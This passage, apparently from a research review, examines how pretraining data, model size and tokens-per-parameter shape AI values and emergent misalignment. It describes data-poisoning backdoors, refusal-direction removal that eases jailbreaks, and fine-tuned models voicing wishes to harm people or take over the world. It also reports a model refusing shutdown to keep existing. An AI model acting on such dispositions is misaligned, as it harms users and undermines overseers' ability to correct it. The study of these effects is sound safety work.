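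Any of these could be the cause, or none of them directly. The smaller models may have been too weak for the harder tests. After ordinary pretraining, the smaller model got 26% of the constitution questions right, when guessing would give 25%, and the larger one got 55%. The smaller model did learn something from the comments, because with an early start it reached 37%, 11 points above ordinary pretraining. The gain was about the same at the larger size. Perhaps both models learned the values about equally well, and only the larger one could apply them to unfamiliar cases.

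Two more training runs would help distinguish between these explanations. The table lists them alongside the existing runs, with each model's loss predicted from the refitted Chinchilla formula given earlier. The formula was fitted to different data, so the predicted losses are useful only for comparing rows.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Already trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
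| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 59 | 2.31 | Yes |
| 3 billion | 100 billion | 33 | 2.26 | No |
| 1.7 billion | 500 billion | 294 | 2.22 | No |
| 3 billion | 500 billion | 167 | 2.17 | Yes |

The two missing models have a similar predicted loss, although their ratios differ ninefold. If general ability explains the result, the advantage of an early start should be about equal in both, between 4 and 19 points. If the number of tokens explains it, the advantage should be close to 19 points in the small model with 500 billion tokens and near 4 in the larger model with 100 billion. If the ratio explains it, the small model with 500 billion tokens should show the largest advantage of all four. Based on the compute use the team reports, training both missing models once would take about 5,200 GPU-hours, less than one run of the existing 3-billion-parameter model. Comparing an early start with a late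 one would require at least two versions of each missing model.

The original result also rests on few independent runs. The model with comments at both stages branched off from the early-start model, and the mid-training model branched off from the ordinary one. The five models at each size therefore come from three pretraining runs, only one of which had comments from the start. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between runs. A 19-point gap is probably too large to come from chance variation in one run, but the 4-point gap at the smaller size could easily be noise.

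### How firmly the values held

Before fine-tuning, the larger early-start model led the ordinary one by only 2.8 points on both the constitution questions and the dilemmas. Fine-tuning widened these leads to 11.5 and 18.2 points, respectively. The comments therefore seem to have mainly changed what the model learned from the later conversations.

Fine-tuning has to connect the assistant to the character from pretraining, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding. When they fine-tuned on the same prompts but with ordinary answers, most of the gain on the dilemmas disappeared. A developer who puts values into pretraining and then uses an unrelated post-training set might see little benefit.

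Some of the content did come from pretraining. The team removed every conversation that cited a given article of the constitution, fine-tuned on the rest, and checked whether the model still cited that article where it was relevant. Averaged over five articles, the early-start model cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning. The ordinary model never cited it, because nothing in its training had revealed that the article existed.

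To test robustness, the team trained the finished assistants further on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them got worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, but the early-start models kept their lead. Refusals weakened more, with the success rate of plainly harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and an early start gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage to both values and refusals.

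The team also edited the models' weights to remove an internal direction that triggers refusals. This made every model much easier to jailbreak, but the early-start models still scored best on the two value tests. Although the values also weakened, they seem to depend less on any one mechanism than the refusals do.

The result was reversed in one category of dilemma, where the ordinary model was the least likely to choose actions that resist human attempts to modify an AI. Some categories are small, so this may be a fluke, but it matters for interpreting the other results, because a model whose values are harder to remove is safer only if those values are right, and developers who find a mistake will want a model that accepts correction.

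The published robustness tests used the 3-billion-parameter models, so they don't show whether values hold better as the token budget grows. These models were trained on 167 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the roughly 2,500 at which OLMo-1B began to get worse after fine-tuning. If overtraining makes pretrained values fragile, this study would not have detected it.

### Pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI

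In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much about AI behaving badly. They trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 tokens per parameter. Their results give some idea of how much of an effect survives ordinary post-training.

In each test question, an AI must choose between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, such as making its successor loyal to its own goals. For each of 2,671 questions, language models generated about 2,800 documents that show an AI choosing the aligned action in a similar situation and explain why it rejects the alternative. These documents included news articles, research papers and stories, and made up about 1% of the training text. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

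Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On the questions without matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios, but these questions were still in the same genre as the ones with matching documents. Stories about kind AI companions in low-stakes settings worked much less well, which suggests that the documents have to resemble the situations in which developers want the model to behave well.

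Post-training reduced the difference between the two models, but roughly two thirds of it remained. Both models received the same 2.15 million example conversations and then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The ordinary model's rate fell to 34.9%, while the rate of the model with added documents rose slightly to 13.2%, so the gap shrank from about 36 points to 22. When the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 33.5% and 9.3%, a gap of 24 points.

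The effect of pretraining text can reverse after post-training. Documents about misaligned AI raised a model's misalignment rate from 45% to 51% before post-training, but afterwards its rate was 26.9%, lower than the baseline model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

They also varied when the good documents appeared, which allows a comparison with Synthetic Persona Pretraining:

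| When the model read the good documents | Tokens of added documents | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| In mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| In a final billion tokens after mid-training | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Tice and colleagues conclude that late insertion provides most of the benefit, whereas in Minder's experiments it barely improved results on the dilemmas. The material may explain the difference, since Tice's documents describe how an AI should act in situations much like the test, while Minder's comments respond to ordinary web pages. Late training may be enough to teach specific conduct but not to change how a model weighs values in unfamiliar cases.

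The table also gives weak evidence that values learned early hold up better in post-training. Post-training raised the misalignment rate by 4 points in the model trained on the documents throughout, by 18 in the mid-training model and by 14 in the last model. But the first model was trained on eleven times as much of this material, so its stability might come from quantity rather than timing. The questions were also worded slightly differently before and after post-training.

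After further training on 730 million tokens of harmless data (Python exercises and multiple-choice questions), the models' misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. The ordinary model did not drift back towards its pretraining rate of 45%, although elasticity predicts that it would. But when the group fine-tuned the models on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice, all of them started to behave badly on unrelated topics too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The good documents did not consistently protect against this.

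All of these models are the same size and were trained on nearly the same number of tokens, so the study provides no evidence about scale, which Tice's group lists as an open question. The same gap exists for reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases in them to the pretrained model and reports that more preference data can narrow the differences, but it leaves the effects of model size and data quantity for later work.

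### When a model first represents good and bad character

If the concepts behind values formed only late in pretraining, a larger token budget would give a model more time to learn from text that conveys values. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined when four such concepts appear: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

At each of 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, they had the model continue text about a character with the trait and text about a character with the opposite trait, such as a man who wants to do harm and one who doesn't. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, and subtracted the average for one kind of text from the average for the other. The difference is a direction in activation space. To check that this direction represents the trait, they added it to the activations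 while the model wrote about something neutral and measured whether the trait became more visible.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of training. They may have existed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherently. The effect of the "evil" direction levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, or fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because evil characters are common online and simple to portray, while humour requires more skill with language.

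The first usable directions were still crude, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The similarity rose steadily with further training. Directions from early checkpoints could still steer the fully post-trained assistant. Most of these results also held for a second model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through training. But in that model, "evil" directions from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

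Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that developers should therefore intervene early in pretraining, but the timing alone doesn't establish this. If a model has a concept of cruelty almost from the start and keeps it, developers could also use that concept later, in mid-training or post-training. A model can also have a direction for evil without being disposed to evil, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without being disposed to murder. A model needs some idea of cruelty to avoid it.

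The result narrows down what a larger token budget could add. Both of Minder's runs went far beyond 2 tokens per parameter, so the smaller models probably had simple concepts of good and bad character. They may have lacked finer distinctions, such as when loyalty to a patient justifies hiding a fact from a regulator. If such distinctions develop as late as humour does, early comments might start to affect how a model handles hard dilemmas only after a long training run. But the study followed one run of each model and didn't vary the number of parameters, so it shows when in training these concepts develop, but not whether the timing depends on the ratio or on the number of tokens.

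### Does a larger corpus dilute value-bearing text?

Minder's group kept the share of documents with comments at about 10%, so a corpus five times as large had about five times as many comments. A developer with a fixed collection of value-bearing text faces a different problem. If the collection has V tokens and the model has N parameters and r training tokens per parameter, the collection's share of the training text is

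share = V / (r · N)

If a model's size and the amount of pretraining data meant to teach it values stay fixed, training on ten times as many tokens makes that data's share of the total ten times smaller. Whether this weakens the values depends on whether the share or the absolute amount of that data determines how strongly the model learns them.

The amount of compute the method needs depends on the answer. Minder's larger models were trained on 500 billion tokens of text, including about 2.7 billion tokens of comments. In a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, like that of K2-Horizon 7B, the same comments would make up 0.012% of the text instead of 0.55%. Keeping the share constant would require about 120 billion tokens of comments. Generating the original comments took about 13,000 GPU-hours, so generating the larger set would take around 570,000.

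Research on data poisoning provides the best evidence that absolute amounts of data can matter more than proportions. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to make a model respond in a particular way to a trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that the number of planted documents needed for the attack to work stayed nearly constant, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

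In the main experiments, every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models also saw more clean text. More clean text may dilute the planted documents, while larger models may learn more from each one, and these two effects could have cancelled out. In side experiments, the group trained its two smallest models on half and double the usual number of tokens, and the attack worked about as well at all three ratios. This suggests little dilution between roughly 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, but current small models are trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

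An implanted response to a trigger is also not a value. It applies in one narrow situation, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. A language model learns what tends to follow a given context, so if the trigger phrase occurs only in the planted documents, the model learns what follows it from those documents alone, however large the corpus is. Honesty, by contrast, is relevant in many contexts. Every advertisement, forum argument and spy novel is some evidence about how people speak, and a larger corpus contains more of them.

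By this reasoning, dilution should depend on how much other text competes for the same context. In one version of their experiment, Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from the corpus and then added the good documents. Before post-training, the misalignment rate was 4.2%, compared with 9.2% when the competing text remained. After post-training the difference largely vanished, and without a system prompt it reversed slightly. A one percent share of well-targeted text was thus enough to outweigh most of the web's text about AI, at least at 80 tokens per parameter.

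Minder's comments might resist dilution better, because in pretraining the special marker appears only before a comment. But the marker seems to matter little, since the results barely changed when the team used a different one in fine-tuning. The model therefore probably recognizes the character by its way of speaking, which many human writers share to some degree.

In separate experiments with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean data gradually weakened a planted response. Spreading text evenly through the corpus partly avoids this problem, because the model keeps training on it until pretraining ends. The effect of text added at only one point is more likely to fade as more tokens follow it.

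Studies that compare different kinds of value training often change the amount of text as well. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), one model learned compassion from 5.12 million relevant tokens of mid-training documents, and another learned it from 0.19 million tokens of example answers. The first model's advantage could come from the format or from training on 27 times as many tokens. To measure dilution itself, researchers would have to put the same set of comments into corpora of different sizes, train models of the same size on them, and give those models identical post-training. Minder's group has published its data and code, and its smaller set of 10 million comments would be a natural choice for the 500-billion-token corpus.

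## Do larger models draw broader lessons from narrow fine-tuning?

The bad-advice experiments of Tice and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on one kind of example can change a model's values on subjects the examples never touch. How far the change spreads may depend on the model's size. If larger models learn something more abstract from the same examples, a small dataset could teach them a broad value or corrupt one. Larger models also tend to have fewer training tokens per parameter, so an effect of size can easily be mistaken for an effect of the ratio.

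### What models of different sizes learn from the same text

An early sign that size changes how examples generalize came from Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They estimated which pretraining texts had contributed most to a given answer. An influence function approximates how the log-probability of the answer would change if developers added one more copy of a text to the training data:

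influence ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(θ)

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the model's loss on the added text, and each ∇ describes how f or L responds to small changes in the parameters θ. The matrix G accounts for the curvature of the loss, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A text with an influence of 1 would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

In one example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to shutdown. The assistant refuses, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts mostly just shared words with this answer. One described Anglican churches in colonial America, which had "grown accustomed to existing" without a bishop, and another described an Israeli coalition with no right to continue existing. For a model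 with 52 billion parameters, the top texts shared few words with the answer but had a similar theme. They included a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew prepares to abandon its computer, Hal, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

This difference could matter for values. A disposition tied to particular words would appear only when those words do, while one learned from a theme could appear in any situation with that theme, including ones the model's developers never thought of.

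However, the method describes small changes around the finished model, so it would miss larger reorganizations during training. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining data, and they studied pretrained models smaller than the assistant that had written the answers. Surprisingly, even in the larger models, a text had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the question.

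Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of model size on supervised fine-tuning (SFT) directly in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained four Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the same 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model also improved well beyond mathematics, rising from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. The 8- and 4-billion-parameter models improved less, and the smallest gained little or got worse, even at mathematics. The smallest model also kept writing very long answers, which suggests that it had copied the style of careful reasoning without learning to reason better.

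What a model already knows seems to matter at least as much as its size. Ren and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. This training raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 77.8% to 91.5%. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5%.

Training on the mathematics problems also made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Excuses for helping, such as a claim that the request was educational, appeared in 6.3% of answers before training and 67.3% after it. When the models were trained on the same solutions without the long reasoning, the figure was 31.0%. Ren's group suspects that the models learned to keep looking for a way past any obstacle, including a refusal policy.

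Some evidence suggests that size makes less difference than this. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry, 2025) found that when the training data change, the predictions of small and large language models generally change in closely correlated ways, though not identically. This is compatible with the other results, because two models can agree on which of several datasets makes an answer more likely even if one responds more strongly or for a more abstract reason. The correlation means that a developer can use a small model to learn something about how a large one will respond to new data, though emergent misalignment may be an exception.

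### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in about 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected for showing the effect well, and in about 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

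The control experiments suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The fine-tuned model still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests, so the effect differs from a loss of refusals.

Betley's group also tested how many distinct examples the effect requires. Models trained on 500 examples, repeated many times to keep the number of training steps the same, became less misaligned than models trained on all 6,000. One would expect this if repetition lets a model learn the particular examples, while variety pushes it towards something more general.

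### Thirteen models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters

The most direct evidence on size comes from Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned two copies each of GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, one copy on insecure code and the other on secure code, with a single pass over 5,400 examples. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored every completion for alignment from 0 to 10.

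The sentences were meant not to suggest a bad ending. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship". The copy trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life. The gap between the two copies' average scores measures emergent misalignment and excludes any damage that fine-tuning on code does by itself.

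The researchers repeated the experiment with a second random seed. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) had a significant gap both times. The gaps were 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.0 and 1.2 points for Qwen3-235B. Three others had a significant gap in one run, and the remaining seven never did. GPT-4o had a gap of 2.4 points. OpenAI has not published its size, but the researchers estimated it at 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67 (p = 0.012).

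When fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 open models became misaligned, and the correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90. Size therefore seems to affect how misaligned models become, even when all of them are misaligned to some degree. But questions about harm and safety are much closer to medical advice than to code, so the medical result is less clearly a case of models drawing a broad lesson from narrow data.

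Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation for insecure code depends heavily on a few very large models, which also come from particular families. The correlation may reflect a threshold around 200 billion parameters rather than a steady increase. The fine-tuning setup also varied with size. They chose each model's learning rate by rule of thumb, and adapters built to the same specification had more trainable parameters in larger models.

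Their results also include comparisons between models of nearly the same size. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average gap of 3.7, while its base version, which has the same number of parameters, had a gap of 1.8. Among the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the base model had the larger average gap, at 1.5 compared with about zero for the instruction-tuned one. Post-training can apparently make a model more or less susceptible without changing its size, and these differences are as large as many of the differences between sizes.

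Models that started with better alignment scores lost more when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), but initial alignment did not predict the gap between copies trained on insecure and secure code (r = −0.15). Well-aligned models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind, much as elasticity or progressive sensitivity would suggest.

### Misalignment that appears after the task is learned

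"Overtrained" in the title of Schreiber and Goldstein's paper means that fine-tuning continued past convergence, after the model had learned the intended task. It does not refer to the number of pretraining tokens per parameter.

They saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and, for the seven runs on open models that ended in misalignment, looked for the last checkpoint without a significant gap. By then, the models had on average already learned 93% of the task, measured by how readily they wrote insecure code on new problems:

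| Model | Run | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment (of 40 steps) | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87% |

Each step used 128 examples, so DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly mastered the task after about 1,000. Training on the other 4,000 or so added little to its skill at writing insecure code but changed its behaviour broadly. Stopping early would have kept most of the skill and avoided most of the harm.

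The model learned a narrow rule first and a broader one later. Unlike in grokking, the first stage was not memorization, since the model saw every example only once and had already learned to write insecure code for problems outside the training set.

GPT-4o's developer doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This kept 97.7% of task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

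How well early stopping works depends on the data. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the total fall in training loss, and no model passed 90% without becoming misaligned. Truthfulness often declined later. In four of the six medical runs with a usable checkpoint before that decline, at least 90% of the fall in loss had occurred by then. With insecure code, truthfulness sometimes declined much sooner. In one run of Llama-3.1-70B, it declined before the model showed any progress on the task.

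A model can also show no significant gap and still have changed. The researchers gave two early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. Early-stopped Qwen3-235B then gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the 52–53% of the fully trained version and well above the 21–27% of the version trained on secure code. In this model, stopping early seems to have hidden much of the misalignment without preventing it. The results were better for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose early-stopped version gave misaligned answers to the "evil" prompt 45% of the time, compared with 36% after training on secure code and 74% after full training.

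Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the skill was harder to separate from the harm. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew steadily as training loss fell. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, and none produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same training loss. Financial advice, like medical advice, resembles the questions researchers use to measure misalignment. The two studies may also disagree partly because they measure learning differently, since a model's loss can keep falling after it does a task reliably.

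In Ren's experiments, the wanted generalization also came late. After one pass over the mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter model had improved little outside mathematics and had got worse at following instructions. Most of the broad gains came during the next seven passes. If values generalize in the same way, a developer who stops training early to avoid accidental lessons might also miss the intended ones.

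### Is there a relation with size below 200 billion parameters?

Among smaller models, the evidence for an effect of size is weak and contradictory. Craig Dickson tested models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters in 2025. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the larger models in that study were, if anything, less misaligned (the correlation between size and misalignment was −0.63, p = 0.07), but misalignment was rare in all of the models.

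The broadest test so far is EMERGE, a benchmark introduced by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and left out test questions from the same domain as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour they calculated

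shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always behaves badly.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
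| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Domingues and colleagues report no clear relation with model size, and the rank correlation between parameter count and average shift in the table is only −0.12. But their largest model has 70 billion parameters, far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Their results for insecure code agree, since the EMERGE models fine-tuned on it averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley's group selected.

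The results conflict for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study by James Chua and colleagues in which medical fine-tuning made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B at most 9%. In EMERGE, Qwen3-8B changed slightly more than Qwen3-32B. EMERGE averages over many datasets and behaviours, which might hide a large difference in one of them, but a strong general effect of size should still appear in the average.

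Some of the variation in EMERGE has little to do with values. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its large shift may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because its unusual architecture left the adapters fewer places to act. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, and single runs can mislead. Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs of Llama-3.1-70B gave gaps of 1.0 and 2.1.

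The scores for separate behaviours also show that a model can learn a lesson strongly without generalizing it broadly. Gemma-4-31B's deception score rose about as much as Llama-3.3-70B's, but most of its other behaviours hardly changed, so its average shift was low. Separate scores are therefore more informative about how broadly models generalize than a single misalignment rate.

### Surface features and distance from the training data

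Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest that details of the training data can matter as much as anything about the model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on sound financial advice, then on risky advice again. With the original data, about 40 examples of sound advice seemed enough to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model a second time.

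Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller reward models rely more on answer length than larger ones do. In a comparison of value robustness across model sizes, a difference in answer length between two datasets might therefore affect small and large models differently, and that could be mistaken for a difference in how robust their values are.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argue that one can predict before fine-tuning where misalignment will spread. They recorded the original model's internal activations for the training prompts and for 822 other prompts, and measured how far each of the 822 was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

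Format also had a large effect. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, with the same content, and insecure code as advice. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower with the code version. They also compared fine-tuned models with models that were simply told to be evil, and found no consistent relation between misalignment and distance in the models told to be evil. This counts against the common idea that narrow fine-tuning switches a model to an evil character that shows up everywhere.

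Li and colleagues tested models with 14 billion to 32 billion parameters and didn't compare sizes, but their result suggests how size might matter. Distance depends on how a model represents its prompts. A small model might represent insecure code mainly as code, far from a question about what to do when bored. If very large models represent texts by theme, as the influence results suggest, they might place insecure code closer to other ways of harming someone who trusted the assistant. Bad medical advice is close to such cases for nearly any model. This would explain why medical advice misaligned every model in Schreiber and Goldstein's study while insecure code reliably misaligned only the largest. This is speculation, but researchers could check it with little effort by measuring these distances in models of different sizes.

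### Well-learned tasks spread misalignment further

Larger models usually contain more knowledge, which may be enough to make a lesson from narrow fine-tuning generalize. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* with an artificial language, which let them keep the model's size fixed.

Each prompt in the language is a series of steps, and each step is a short string of tokens. A domain, like medicine or finance, determines which steps can occur and in what order. A task determines which steps the model must repeat in its answer. Every task has two equally coherent versions of the right answer, such as the last step or the first. The group pretrained a small language model on all of this, trained it to give version 1 everywhere, and then fine-tuned it to give version 2 for one task in one domain. Version 2 stands in for misalignment,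 although it is harmless. The experiment tests how often the model then gives version 2 in other domains.

Some of the six tasks were harder than others, so the model answered them less accurately before the last fine-tuning. Version 2 spread much further for tasks the model had learned well. Because hard tasks might be harder to misalign, Askin and colleagues also divided the spread by the amount of misalignment in the domain used for fine-tuning. This weakened the pattern but didn't eliminate it. They suggest that a model handles a well-learned task with the same internal computation in every domain, so a change in one domain affects them all. For a poorly learned task, it may use separate methods in separate domains, so a change in one doesn't affect the others.

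The pretraining data also mattered, mainly for hard tasks. Raising the share of version 2 in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased its later spread to other domains from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

Six tasks and one small model are thin evidence, but unlike comparisons between commercial models, the experiment kept model size fixed while the tasks differed in how well the model had learned them. So a lesson can spread further without any change in size. If the same holds for values, a model that understands honesty well and uses one concept of it in every subject should be easier to make either honest or dishonest with a few examples.

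In the same study, real language models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters generalized by task more than by subject. Misaligned tutoring in medicine spread to tutoring in finance or sports more than to criticism or summaries about medicine. Realignment was less particular. Good examples of almost any one task in one subject brought misalignment close to zero everywhere. (The group also found that misalignment can pass from one model to another through distillation.)

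### How closely size and the ratio move together

None of these studies deliberately varied the number of pretraining tokens per parameter, but it varied anyway. The Qwen3 technical report gives 36 trillion training tokens for the whole family. Ren's four models therefore range from about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest to 2,600 for the largest, and the models that generalized best had the fewest tokens per parameter.

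The same is true of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. The table covers the ten with published token counts, so it leaves out GPT-4o and OpenAI's two open models. The gap is the average over the available runs on insecure code.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter (total) | Tokens per active parameter | Misalignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 14.8 | 22 | 400 | 3.74 |
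| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 14.8 | 22 | 400 | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 36 | 153 | 1,636 | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 15 | 214 | 214 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 15 | 214 | 214 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30.5 | 36 | 1,180 | 10,909 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30.5 | 36 | 1,180 | 10,909 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 15 | 1,875 | 1,875 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 15 | 1,875 | 1,875 | 0.20 |
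| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | 36 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0.00 |

The DeepSeek rows use the token count of DeepSeek-V3, on which V3.1 builds. Further training on long documents would raise the ratio slightly.

The largest model has 168 times as many parameters as the smallest, while the amount of training data varies by a factor of only 2.4. The ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore little more than an inverse measure of model size. Its correlation with total parameters is −0.98 on logarithmic scales.

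Size and the ratio predict misalignment about equally well. For these ten models, the gap has a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of total parameters and −0.81 with the logarithm of tokens per parameter. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether models draw broader lessons because they are larger or because they have less data per parameter. Greater capability could also explain the result, since the largest models are also the most capable.

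The correlations are weaker when counting only active parameters: 0.50 with size and −0.48 with the ratio. Llama-3.1-70B uses more parameters per token than DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen3-235B, yet it wasn't consistently misaligned. If this pattern holds, total capacity matters more than computation per token. But only two of the model families contain mixture-of-experts models with published token counts, and they differ from the Llama models in many other ways.

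The models with the most parameters per token learned the broadest lesson from insecure code. This counts against the simple idea that spare capacity leads models to store examples separately, because these models should then have learned the narrowest lesson. Spare capacity might still favour narrow lessons, but then some other advantage of these models must outweigh it.

EMERGE includes two models that differ in size but have nearly the same ratio. Google trained Gemma-3-4B on 4 trillion tokens and Gemma-3-12B on 12 trillion, or about 1,000 tokens per parameter for each. Their average shifts were almost identical, at 0.217 and 0.220. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were trained on the same amount of data, and Qwen3-8B, which therefore had four times as much data per parameter, shifted slightly more. These four models alone would suggest that size doesn't matter and that misalignment spreads further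 with more data per parameter. The larger models suggest the opposite. Llama-3.3-70B doesn't fit the pattern either, since it had only 214 tokens per parameter but shifted more than any of the four. With one training run per model and dataset, the differences could easily be noise.

The K2-Horizon checkpoints would allow a proper test. After about 4.7 trillion tokens, the 7B model had the same ratio as the finished 32B model, roughly 683 tokens per parameter. Researchers could give the same post-training to this checkpoint and to the finished 7B and 32B models, then fine-tune all three on bad medical advice, which affects models of every size.

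| What determines how far misalignment spreads | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | The two 7B models respond alike, and the 32B model responds more |
| Tokens per parameter | The early 7B checkpoint responds like the 32B model, and the finished 7B model responds less |
| General ability | The early 7B checkpoint responds least, the finished 7B model more, and the 32B model most |

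## How much do the amount and variety of value-training examples matter?

Post-training has its own ratio of training data to trainable parameters. Developers can change it by writing more examples or by training only an adapter. Several studies have varied either the amount of data or the number of trainable parameters, and others have changed what the examples contain.

### A few thousand parameters can change a model's conduct

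The most common adapters leave a weight matrix W fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

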